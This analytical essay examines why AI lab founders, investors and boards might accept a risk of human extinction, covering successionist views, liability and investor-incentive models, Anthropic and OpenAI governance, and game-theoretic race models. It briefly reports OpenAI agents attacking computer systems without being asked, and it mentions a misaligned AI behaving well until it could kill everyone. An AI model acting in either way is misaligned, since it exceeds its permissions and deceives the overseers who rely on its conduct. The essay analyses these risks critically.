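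Harris quoted no builder who had said this. His example was an imagined head of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, who consoles himself that the god he built speaks Chinese. His closest evidence was a summary from an unnamed friend who had interviewed many people at the top of AI companies. The friend reported that many of them, when pressed, say that digital life will inevitably replace biological life and that this is good. According to the friend, they have an "ego religious intuition" that they will somehow be part of it, and they think they will die either way, so they would rather light the fire and see what happens. The Singju Post's transcript gives no names and no count of how many people said each part. Bartlett called the description perfect, but he had said earlier that he usually hears about such conversations "one step removed".

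Harris doesn't seem to think ego is the main cause. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Sam Harris that the arms race was "the only story that matters", according to The Singju Post (2026).

Another difficulty with this idea is that fame needs an audience. If everyone is dead, only the AI is left to credit the builder. She would have to care about the AI's opinion, or about having built it even though no one would ever know. If she did, we would expect her to insist on being first even when a rival's system would be safer, and to care more about her name than her share of the profits.

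### Making way for successors

Some people think that AI may rightly take over from humanity, as children take over from their parents. This aim could be fulfilled even if AI killed everyone. The best-known example is Google co-founder Larry Page. There are several accounts of his quarrel with Musk. In the one that *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes, Page said that humans would eventually merge with machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources until the best won. Musk objected that the machines would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital forms of life.

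Musk has told the story more than once. In 2023 he said that Page "did not care about AI safety, or at least at the time he didn't" (Fortune, 2023). At the 2026 trial he said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had answered that this would be fine as long as artificial intelligence survived (Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*). This is by far the harshest version, and Musk gave it while suing OpenAI, more than a decade after the insult that he says led him to start the company. Page may have said it, but predicting that the best intelligence will win is very different from approving of human extinction.

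Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn by trial and error, has been more explicit. In a talk he asked his audience to imagine that AIs take over and "kill us all", then asked, "is it so bad?" He thought it arrogant to suppose that the human form should last for ever. Sutskever sounded similar in 2019, when he said that the future would be good for the AIs "regardless" and that it would be nice if it were good for humans too. But Truthdig also quotes him comparing humans with animals in the path of a new road, which reads more as a warning than as approval.

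People can welcome AI successors without accepting being killed by them, just as parents hope their children will outlive them but don't want their children to kill them. A person could want AI minds to inherit the universe in a thousand years, after a long period of living alongside people, and still want to live to old age herself. She would have no reason to rush, because successors who arrived a century later could flourish just as well. Only someone who approves of the killing, or would accept it to bring about successors, has given up the preference for survival.

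Yudkowsky and Soares object that people like Page and Sutton wrongly assume that greater intelligence brings greater goodness. They agree that never building smarter-than-human minds would be a tragedy, so their objection doesn't depend on favouring our own species. It rests on the orthogonality thesis, which Häggström summarises as the claim that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence. A superintelligence could devote itself to making paperclips, and winning every contest for resources wouldn't show that its goal was good.

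A defender of succession could reply that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is good and then pursue it. This may be true, but nobody has shown it, and a mistake would be permanent. Someone who cares about worthy successors should therefore be as cautious as someone who cares about people, and should spend heavily on finding out what her AI values and whether it has experiences. The difference is that she would dislike keeping AI under human control permanently.

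Leaders at OpenAI have rejected the idea. In September 2026 Altman wrote that the company was "unapologetically on Team Humanity", and in November he and Brockman said they strongly disagreed with gradually handing control to AI, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

### How common these aims are

Lab leaders most often say that they want to help others, but they would say so whatever their real motive, so the number of such statements is weak evidence. Curiosity is a less flattering motive, which makes people who confess to it more believable. None of the leaders quoted here has admitted to wanting power for himself, and most of the accusations come from rivals or former partners. Yudkowsky and Soares think that only a few scientists and chief executives would accept human extinction for the sake of succession by AI, and that many more are indifferent to the danger.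 Harris's friend makes the view sound much more common. Both are impressions formed by people who campaign against the labs. Neither Page nor Sutton runs a frontier lab today.

Much less is known about the thousands of ordinary employees. Coxon reported a belief at Anthropic that the company had to get there first, which is an argument about rivals. Truthdig reported that an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" called worrying about when AGI will arrive "idle anxiety, outside your control", which expresses resignation and doesn't reveal an aim.

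Researchers do not appear to have published a survey of what lab staff would accept a risk of death for. Such a survey would not be hard to write. Researchers could ask whether an employee would still want her lab to continue if a rival could do the work more safely, if superintelligence would arrive only after her death, if nobody would ever learn of her part in it, or if humans would die out while their successors flourished. The answers would need to be anonymous, because someone who would say yes to the last question has good reason not to tell her employer or neighbours.

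## Why a company may ignore the risk of destroying itself

Some employees may have aims they would die for, but most of a company's owners want a return on their money. Economists usually model a firm as maximising the value of its future profits, and human extinction would end those profits. If *V* is the firm's value if people survive, and *p* is the chance that they don't, the firm is worth (1 − *p*) × *V*, so it should spend money to make extinction less likely.

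The model also predicts how much a company should pay to reduce the risk. When Anthropic listed in November 2026 at $83 a share, its outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would therefore be worth about $11 billion to its owners. It would also save 80 million lives on average. Those lives are worth $800 trillion at the $10 million per life that Jones uses for Americans, and $8 trillion even at $100,000 per life. A company that considered only its own value would do some safety work, but would stop long before doing enough for everyone else.

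### Reputation, liability and insurance

Firms usually have other reasons to be careful. Customers leave a company whose products hurt people, courts make it compensate the victims, and insurers raise its premiums. These pressures work only if customers, courts and insurers still exist after the accident.

Anthropic's prospectus describes danger largely in terms of such losses. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes the prospectus's warning that models could develop too fast for adequate safety measures, making "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" more likely. A company suffers these losses only after a disaster that people survive. Fear of them could still lower the risk of extinction, since some precautions prevent both small and large accidents. It would offer less protection against a misaligned system that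 behaved well until it was powerful enough to kill everyone, because customers would have no reason to complain before then.

The prospectus also warns that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could damage the reputation of the whole industry. If so, a careless lab suffers only part of the harm it causes, and the rest falls on other labs, including careful ones. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, accepts that labs may have some profit motive to make AI safe, if customers demand it or the labs fear costly regulation, but argues that fierce competition can distort the calculation.

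Liability is a weak deterrent because a company can pay victims only what it has, and limited liability protects its owners' other property. Lawyers call someone who can't pay a judgment in full "judgment-proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that a person with $30,000 will treat an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 the same as one that makes him liable for $30,000. Similarly, an electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because the company could never lose more than its $100 million.

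Shavell's model also shows how the cap affects the care that such a company takes. Let *x* be what it spends on care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident at that level of care, *h* the harm an accident would do and *a* the company's assets. The best level of care for society minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*.

But if the company must pay for any accident it causes, has less than *h* and is neutral about risk, it minimises

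*x* + *p*(*x*) × *a*.

A company stops spending on care when another dollar would reduce its expected liability by less than a dollar. Suppose the nuclear plant could do $5 billion of damage, fifty times the electricity company's assets. The company would then not spend a dollar to prevent $49 of expected harm. If its assets were small enough, it would take no care at all.

If courts awarded $10 million for each death, a disaster that killed 110,000 people would cause damages equal to Anthropic's $1.1 trillion value at its listing price, and its owners would reach the cap on their losses. They would lose no more money if the disaster killed ten million people, or everyone.

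Shavell finds that the problem is less serious when a company is liable only if it was negligent. A company that takes proper care then owes nothing, so the care can be worth its cost even if the company could not pay for the full harm. But a court would have to decide what proper care means for a system that nobody knows how to make safe, and no court would exist to do so if AI killed everyone.

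Insurance can make a company pay in advance for harm it could not afford later, but the company has little reason to buy it. If the man with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of his premium pays for losses he would never have had to bear. A government could make insurance compulsory. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, concludes that this tends to make companies more careful if insurers can observe how careful they are, and less careful otherwise. Insurers could check a lab's physical security, but they would struggle to check whether its models are aligned, since the lab itself can't be sure. There is also no reason to buy insurance against human extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

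### What share prices leave out

In the argument so far, a company's owners have too little reason to prevent extinction, but they still lose by it. In *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business* (2012), the economist James Miller argued that investors might even favour a more dangerous company. He explains why in *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies*, an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If a huge asteroid may be about to hit the Earth, you should be willing to bet everything you own that it will miss, because if it hits, everyone dies and losing the bet makes no difference.

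Miller supposes that a firm trying to build AGI will either fail harmlessly, make its investors extremely rich or destroy the value of money. Money would lose its value if AI killed everyone, made everything plentiful or brought about some strange world without money. Investors can ignore the possibility that money will lose its value when choosing between investments, because every investment would then be equally worthless. Share prices therefore reflect only the outcomes in which money still matters.

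Suppose a project has a 10 per cent chance of paying back eight times its cost, and otherwise pays nothing. Each dollar invested returns 80 cents on average, so investors refuse. The founder then finds another way to build the same AI, with the same 10 per cent chance of success, but a 50 per cent chance of extinction and a 40 per cent chance of harmless failure. If humanity survives, the chance that the project has succeeded is 10 out of 50, or 20 per cent, and the average return is $1.60 per dollar. Investors should therefore buy shares in this version, even though they refused the safe one.

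The project's average return over all outcomes, including extinction, is still 80 cents. But a dollar kept in cash now has only a 50 per cent chance of being worth anything, so its average value falls from a dollar to 50 cents, which makes the project look better by comparison.

The same arithmetic shows which kinds of safety work investors would reward.

| Plan | Success | Harmless failure | Extinction | Return per dollar if people survive |
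|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 10% | 90% | 0% | $0.80 |
| Deadlier plan | 10% | 40% | 50% | $1.60 |
| Deadlier plan, with some disasters made harmless | 10% | 70% | 20% | $1.00 |
| Deadlier plan, with some disasters turned into successes | 15% | 40% | 45% | $2.18 |

A reliable way to shut down a failing system would turn disasters into harmless failures. It would save more lives than the work in the last row but lower the share price. Investors would welcome research that made the AI both safer and more useful, such as better ways of getting it to follow instructions. Miller's chapter makes the related prediction that a firm might deliberately make its software incompatible with a framework for friendly AGI.

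The argument has a gap, because people don't have to invest. Someone who expects a 50 per cent chance of extinction could spend her dollar now and enjoy it whatever happens later. That may well be better than an investment that returns 80 cents on average over all outcomes. She can use Miller's reasoning to divide her savings between companies, but it also gives her a reason to save less. If enough people saved less, all share prices would tend to fall, but those of the most dangerous companies need not fall further than the rest.

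### The mine with a monster in it

An investor who prefers the deadlier plan must also believe that her money does not change the risk. Luke Muehlhauser, who interviewed Miller for MIRI, objected that investors can't stop an asteroid but can refuse to fund a company that might kill them.

Miller answered with the example of a mine that probably contains mithril, an extremely valuable metal in Tolkien's stories. Digging might also wake a Balrog, a monster that would destroy civilisation. The owner tells a worried investor that he can probably raise the money without her, perhaps from people who don't believe in Balrogs, since she is only one of the many backers he needs. Even if she stopped him, someone else would eventually work the mine, if only because mithril has military uses. If the Balrog is easy to wake, she will die whether or not she invests, so she may as well invest and get a share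 of the mithril.

This is an argument against the effect premise. Miller says a selfish investor should look only at her marginal effect, which for most investors is zero or extremely small. Investing could still be in her interest if the effect were above zero. Suppose she has $10,000 and values her life at $10 million. Her average return is $8,000 under the deadlier plan, against $5,000 if she keeps the money in cash. The extra $3,000 would make up for a 0.03 per cent chance of death. It is hard to believe that $10,000 could add that much to the risk from a company worth a trillion dollars.

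Anthropic increased the number of shares in its IPO from 825 million to about 980 million and still sold them above its announced price range, The Tech Portal reported. The shares closed their first day 17 per cent higher (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). With demand this high, a small investor who stayed away out of fear would not have left Anthropic short of money. But AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC also bought $26 billion of shares in a private sale. Several of these companies make the chips that AI runs on, and they could not so easily tell themselves that refusing would make no difference.

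The strong demand doesn't show that the buyers reasoned as Miller describes, because they may not have believed the warnings in the prospectus. The fall in AI shares after Coxon resigned is also hard to interpret. By Miller's argument, a greater fear of extinction alone is no reason for AI shares to do worse than others. Investors may have become more afraid of regulation.

### Whether the scenario is too extreme

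In a comment published with Miller's chapter, the economist Robin Hanson accepted the reasoning but called its assumptions "quite extreme, and quite unlikely". Miller imagines one public company developing an entire system at once and succeeding so quickly that nobody else can react. Hanson instead expected an industry in which many firms each made a small part of the product and each innovation improved it a little. In *Miller’s Singularity Rising*, a review of Miller's book, Hanson quotes his own earlier comparison to James Bond villains. He thinks it silly to imagine that a few henchmen on a private island could develop better weapons than a major defence contractor, and finds it similarly implausible that one AI could quickly outdo the rest of the world.

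Miller conceded to MIRI that the history of technology supports Hanson's view, and that his own analysis is worthless to anyone who thinks an intelligence explosion sufficiently unlikely. But he saw a significant chance that an AI could go from human-level intelligence to something vastly smarter within days by repeatedly improving its own code.

The industry in 2026 only partly resembles the one Hanson expected. Several labs compete, but each trains a whole general-purpose model rather than a small part of one. Researchers at those labs also worry about AI improving itself, as Miller did.

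Miller's argument about prices also applies when there are several labs. Any one investor's money then matters even less to the total risk, which makes his assumption more plausible. The argument depends more on how quickly the catastrophe happens, and it is strongest for a disaster that comes without much warning. If the catastrophe took years, share prices could fall while people were still alive to care about them, and governments would have time to step in.

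### When the owner is in charge

Hanson also pointed out that a private firm seemed more likely than a public one to attempt something so ambitious. In the United States, a controlling shareholder manages 83.2 per cent of private firms. He thought such an owner would probably take account of outcomes in which money is worthless. Unlike a small shareholder, who can treat the risk as outside her control, a controlling owner decides whether to run it. If her chance of riches were 10 per cent either way, she would not accept a 50 per cent chance of death as well.

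Several frontier labs have owners like this. Anthropic's seven co-founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters through a company called Founder LLC, in which each has one vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* says they have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity. It also reports that SpaceX, which now includes xAI, concentrated power in Musk when it went public.

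By Hanson's reasoning, these labs should be unusually careful if their owners believe in the danger. Amodei's promise to pace Anthropic's work fits that prediction. On the day of the listing, he also said that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", Hindustan Times reported. Anthropic had warned in its filing that its structure might lead to decisions that hurt its financial performance, even in the long term. It would be odd to tell investors this if the founders meant to do whatever shareholders wanted.

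But Anthropic and xAI keep building more powerful models. Musk has publicly warned about the danger, and no shareholder can make him continue. Public shareholders can't outvote Anthropic's founders either. Miller's argument therefore explains why these labs can easily raise money, but not why their founders want to raise it for work that could kill them.

Zuckerberg also controls his company, but he has dismissed fears of an AI takeover, so Hanson's argument gives little reason to expect restraint from him. Founder control also doesn't make a company careful about harming other people. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholder activists who raised the issue.

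Founders who control the votes also need money to pay the lab's bills during a pause. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Of that, $69.8 billion is due within a year, which is slightly more than four times its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Its cash and short-term investments, plus the money from the listing and the private sale, would cover about a quarter of the total. Anthropic could probably afford a pause of some months, but a pause of several years might leave it unable to pay unless it found new investors or persuaded its suppliers to wait.

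### Executives whom a board can replace

In an ordinary public company without a controlling owner, even the chief executive can't simply decide to stop. The directors hire and fire her, and they have legal duties to the company and to the shareholders who elect them. If she gave up a very profitable project because it might kill everyone, she could lose her job to someone who thought the danger was nonsense, and directors who supported her could lose their seats. Each of them may be right that refusing alone would achieve little, so the company could carry on with a project that none of them would have chosen.

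OpenAI's original structure was meant to avoid this. A nonprofit board controlled the business, and its directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* says that Altman helped design the structure so that OpenAI could build powerful AI without the usual market pressures. On 17 November 2023, the board fired him. Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, many of whom had valuable shares in the company, pressed for his return. Within days he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

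An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had led to the firing (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The episode is good evidence that investors and staff can defeat a board that has the law on its side, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the directors had been trying to stop a dangerous model. Staff might have been less keen to have Altman back if their own lives had been at risk.

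### OpenAI's structure in late 2026

OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Directors of such a company must balance the shareholders' interests with those of other people it affects and with a stated public purpose. They may give up profit for safety, and they decide how much. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 per cent of the business and can appoint and remove all its directors.

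The foundation also has a safety committee that can halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Unless the committee intervenes, Altman or someone he designates decides whether to release the model. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law specialist, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. But she worried that many people sit on both boards, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September, can attend meetings of the commercial board but can't vote.

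The foundation has a large financial interest of its own. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) dates that figure to the end of 2025, a year in which the foundation made about $41 million in grants. Halting an important release could cost the foundation billions it might have spent on good causes. A conscientious director might hesitate to halt one for that reason, even if she owned no shares.

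OpenAI is also preparing to sell shares to the public. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported in July that the heads of Nubank and BNY were joining its boards. In November Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, said he thought the company would be ready to list in 2027, according to The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027* (2026). A listing would bring in many small shareholders of the kind Miller had in mind. They could not remove the directors as long as the foundation kept that power, but they could sell their shares and make it harder for OpenAI to raise money.

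### Anthropic's structure in late 2026

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it gives much of the power over its board to people with no money at stake. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. The trust holds one special share that lets it elect four of the seven directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the share carries no right to profits, and that the trust can't dismiss Amodei directly. It would have to elect directors willing to do so.

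The trust may have less power than its four of seven board seats suggest. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* says that one of those four directors can be appointed or removed only with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which it expects the founders to control. If this is right, the trust can freely choose only three directors, while the founders' votes decide the other three. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors on a nominating committee, but The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* says Anthropic is using an exemption to appoint Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, to the committee.

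The founders also helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could protect the company's mission or make the trustees less independent. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts" on their character. He also had not seen an explicit requirement in the prospectus that the board decide whether to release a dangerous model. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, but if management makes those decisions, the committee may hear about one too late.

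Anthropic has protected itself from its shareholders much better than OpenAI had in 2023, since they can't outvote the founders or the trust. But investors, a major business partner and the staff brought Altman back without needing shareholders' votes, and Anthropic depends on all three as well. Nobody yet knows whether Anthropic's trustees would try to stop a profitable model that the founders wanted to release, or whether they would succeed.

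### How much risk each kind of owner would accept

Suppose a project would raise a lab's value by a tenth if humanity survived. The added risk of extinction the lab would accept in exchange depends on who makes the decision.

| Who decides | Highest added risk worth accepting |
|---|---|
| A firm that maximises its own expected value | 9 per cent |
| Small shareholders who each think their money changes nothing | Anything short of certain extinction |
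| A selfish founder in full control who spends $4 million a year | 0.013 per cent |
| Trustees with no financial stake | None, if the only benefit is profit |

The founder's figure comes from Jones's formula with a risk aversion of 2, and assumes that her spending also rises by a tenth. She accepts so little risk because she is already rich. A hired chief executive has no fixed limit, and may accept the project at any level of risk if she expects the board to replace her with someone who will approve it.

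A theory of the firm therefore predicts strong restraint only if the people in charge would die in the disaster and believe that their decision affects whether it happens, or if they have no interest in the profits. It predicts very little restraint from a company that answers to thousands of small shareholders. Anthropic's founders and trustees look much more like the people it expects to hold back. If the founders are selfish and fit Jones's formula, they should continue for such a gain only if they think their own work adds less than about a 1 in 8,000 chance of extinction. They could believe that and still think the total risk is 25 per cent, if they expect other labs to build the same thing without them.

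## Racing when each lab thinks that another will go on

A researcher who is sure that other labs will build superintelligence whatever she does can reject the effect premise, as Musk and Miller's investor do. This is easy to accept from one investor or engineer, but the head of a leading lab needs a stronger argument for it, because what she does can change what her rivals do.

### If we stop, someone else will build it

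The argument usually has three steps:

1. If our lab stops, other labs will build the same thing.
2. They will build it almost as soon as we would have, so stopping would gain very little time.
3. They will build it less safely, or do worse things with it.

If all three are true, the lab's marginal effect on the risk is zero or even negative.

If a single American lab stopped, its rivals would almost certainly go on. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (reposted by StanislavKrym, 2026, as *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If a lab closed, its engineers, customers and investors could also move to its competitors, who might then move faster.

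It is less certain that China would build superintelligence if every American lab stopped. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out that the case for racing assumes that another actor is racing or is likely to. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Chinese companies might still build it through ordinary commercial progress, but perhaps much later.

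The second step is weaker than it looks, because even a short delay is valuable to someone who expects the result to kill her. For a healthy researcher who puts the AI risk at 20 per cent, a three-month delay is worthwhile if it lowers that risk by more than about 0.04 percentage points. A lab in the lead could probably give her those three months by stopping. A lab in third place could not cause that delay directly, but its departure might reduce the pressure on the leaders somewhat.

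It is hard to measure how much pressure one more competitor adds, but people at the labs accept that it adds some. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Altman proposed in 2015 that somebody other than Google should build AI first, and OpenAI became a competitor to Google. Amodei later left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, which gave Google and OpenAI another competitor.

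The third step depends on how much safer one lab is than the next. Not every lab can be the safest, so some of the people who rely on this step must be wrong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei discusses how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He writes that similar but less severe incidents happened at other companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic may well be more careful than its rivals, but Hubinger says it has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. If no lab has such a plan, a superintelligence from the most careful lab might be nearly as likely to kill everyone as one from the least careful.

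These considerations fit into one comparison. Let *w* be the chance that this lab finishes first, and *d* the number of percentage points by which its AI would be safer than a rival's. Let *r* be the number of points that its presence adds to the risk at every lab, by making them all hurry. If somebody is certain to build the AI anyway, the lab's presence lowers the total risk only when

*w* × *d* > *r*.

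If a lab has a one-in-five chance of winning the race, and its AI would be ten percentage points less likely to cause a catastrophe than its rivals' would be, then joining the race lowers the expected risk by two points. The lab still does more harm than good if its presence makes all the labs hurry and that adds more than two points of risk.

Amodei's answer is in effect that *r* is negative, because Anthropic makes its rivals safer. He calls this a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and they have a reason to copy its responsible practices because such practices attract the best staff. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of these practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few people have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz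 (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example also induces others to race towards superintelligence. Both effects could be real. Amodei's story about recruits is decent evidence that labs copy what attracts staff, but the practices that attract staff may not be the ones that would prevent extinction.

The third step also contains a claim about who would control the AI. Amodei says that not building the technology could simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". That would make losing the race worse and may be an excellent reason to build the technology, but it isn't a reason to expect fewer deaths from misaligned AI.

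Even if all three steps are sound, they apply only to a lab that stops alone. The people running several labs could each be right that stopping alone would achieve nothing, even though stopping together would save all their lives.

### A game for two labs

Suppose that two labs each have a founder who considers only her own future and must choose between racing and pausing. She values death at 0, winning the race alive at 1, a joint pause at 0.8, and living in a world where the rival has won at 0.5. If both race and survive, she is equally likely to have won or lost, so that outcome is worth 0.75 to her. She multiplies each value by her chance of surviving to enjoy it.

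| What the labs do | Extinction risk 10% if one races, 15% if both do | 25% if one races, 30% if both do | 25% if one races, 60% if both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| She races, rival pauses | 0.90 × 1 = 0.90 | 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 | 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 |
| Both race | 0.85 × 0.75 = 0.638 | 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525 | 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30 |
| She pauses, rival races | 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 | 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 |

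At risks of 10 and 15 per cent, she should race whatever the rival does. If the rival pauses, racing gives her 0.90 instead of 0.80, and if the rival races, it gives her 0.638 instead of 0.45. The rival faces the same choice, so both race and get 0.638 each, although a joint pause would have given each of them 0.80. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to pause achieves nothing because each founder would do better by breaking it, so they need someone who can enforce an agreement.

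At 25 and 30 per cent, the game is a stag hunt. The founder prefers to pause if the rival pauses, because 0.80 is more than 0.75, and to race if the rival races, because 0.525 is more than 0.375. Neither founder would want to break a joint pause, but each has to trust the other enough to begin one.

If the danger is 25 per cent with one lab racing and 60 per cent with two, pausing is better whatever the rival does: 0.80 against 0.75 if the rival pauses, and 0.375 against 0.30 if the rival races. Joining a rival who is already racing adds so much danger that a lab would do better to let the rival win. A founder who believed these numbers would have no excuse for racing, however little she trusted the rival.

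The boundary between the first two games is the break-even risk, below which racing alone beats a joint pause. With her values, the risk from one racer must be below 1 − 0.8/1, or 20 per cent, because compared with a joint pause she would lose four times as much by dying as she would gain by winning. If she would lose nine times as much, the boundary would be 10 per cent, and if 99 times as much, 1 per cent. Some people therefore deny that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. Anyone who quotes Hubinger's odds and would lose more than nine times as much by dying as she would gain by winning should want to pause if she knew that the others would.

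By Jones's formulas, many rich founders are in that position. If winning brought her only money, the woman who spends $400,000 a year would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma once the risk passed 1.4 per cent.

Labs in a stag hunt can still find it hard to stop racing. In the middle game, a founder does better by pausing only if she thinks her rival is more than 75 per cent likely to pause too. If she had four rivals who decided independently, and any one of them could spoil the pause by racing, she would have to be about 93 per cent sure that each would pause. Founders who all want to stop could therefore go on racing for years because none of them is sure enough that the others will stop.

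The middle game also shows that she can accept the effect premise and still race, because the preference premise fails. When the rival races, her joining in raises the risk of extinction from 25 to 30 per cent. She knows this and joins anyway, because she would rather accept the extra five percentage points of risk than lose.

### How bad losing has to seem

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model an AI race in which teams may dislike losing to a rival, a dislike they call enmity, *e*. A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival builds a successful one. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as disaster. If disaster means death, a team with an enmity of 0.5 would be as willing to toss a coin between winning and dying as to watch a rival win safely,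 which is a very strong dislike of losing. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, give an example with an enmity of 0.4, where a rival's victory is 40 per cent as bad as a disaster.

If the disaster is the founder's own death, her enmity, *e*, is the highest risk of death she would accept to beat a safe rival. Suppose the rival is about to build an AI that certainly won't kill anyone, and she can win only by building one that might. If winning and surviving is worth 1 to her and dying is worth 0, losing is worth 1 − *e* and racing is worth her chance of survival, so she should race only if the chance of death is below *e*. She should run a 90 per cent risk only if she thinks losing is more than 90 per cent as bad as dying.

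She will accept worse odds if the rival's AI is dangerous too. If it has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, losing is worth only half as much, and even with an enmity of 0.1 she would accept a 55 per cent risk of death from her own AI to win. If each team responds this way when the other cuts safety, both may end up taking a risk that neither would have chosen at the start.

Armstrong and colleagues calculate where such a process stops. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, and *s* is the chance that its AI is safe. When *μ* is low, cutting corners matters more than skill.

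In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing. The cost is *ε* of extra risk in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

*s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*),

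or at complete safety if that number is more than 1.

If everyone's capability is public, the leader has to take only enough risk to make overtaking unattractive. If it leads by *Δ* and chooses safety *s*, the second team can pass it only by cutting its own safety below *s* − *Δ*. Winning that way is worth at most *s* − *Δ*, and losing is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*, so the second team gains by doing so only if the first value is larger. The leader can therefore keep its safety as high as *Δ*/*e* without being overtaken.

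The following risks of disaster come from their formulas, with *μ* set to 1.

| Enmity | Two teams, capabilities unknown | Two teams, capabilities public | Five teams, capabilities unknown | Five teams, capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 80% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 42% | 60% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 22% |

Enmity between teams greatly increases the risk. Extra teams also increase it, at least in these two versions of the model. At an enmity of 0.5 with capabilities unknown, going from four teams to five raises the risk from 50 to 60 per cent, which is a reason to doubt that adding one more careful lab does no harm. The risk is also higher when teams know how close they are. If the leader is ahead by only 0.01, an enmity of 0.1 produces a 90 per cent risk, so close rivals can race towards likely death even when there is little enmity between them.

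The percentages are not forecasts, since nobody knows what *μ* is for AI. The model also assumes that the first AI settles everything and that teams can't negotiate. But it helps to identify who would race. A selfish founder who wants to live for centuries should have low enmity, because a rival's safe superintelligence would cure her diseases too. Suppose she values her own victory at 1 and a rival's at 0.9, so that surviving a race with even odds of winning is worth 0.95 on average. If the risk of disaster is 25 per cent when only the rival races and 30 per cent when both do, she gets 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675 by pausing and 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665 by racing, so she should let the rival go ahead.

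Fear of losing therefore explains little about people who mainly want AI's benefits for themselves, and much more about people who want power or dread what somebody else would do with AI. Musk's "extreme mental stress" about DeepMind is a sign of high enmity. Altruists can also have high enmity if they expect a rival's victory to be very bad for everyone.

Companies could lower enmity by sharing the prize. Bova and colleagues study a Windfall Clause, in which each firm promises to give away part of any enormous profits it makes. If firms value those donations as much as their own profits, pledging half the prize halves the enmity. In the two-team race with public capabilities, lowering enmity from 0.5 to 0.25 would cut the risk of disaster from 42 to 23 per cent. Bova and colleagues find that firms gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous. The main difficulty is that the winner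 might be powerful enough to break its promise.

### Whether a shared danger cancels out

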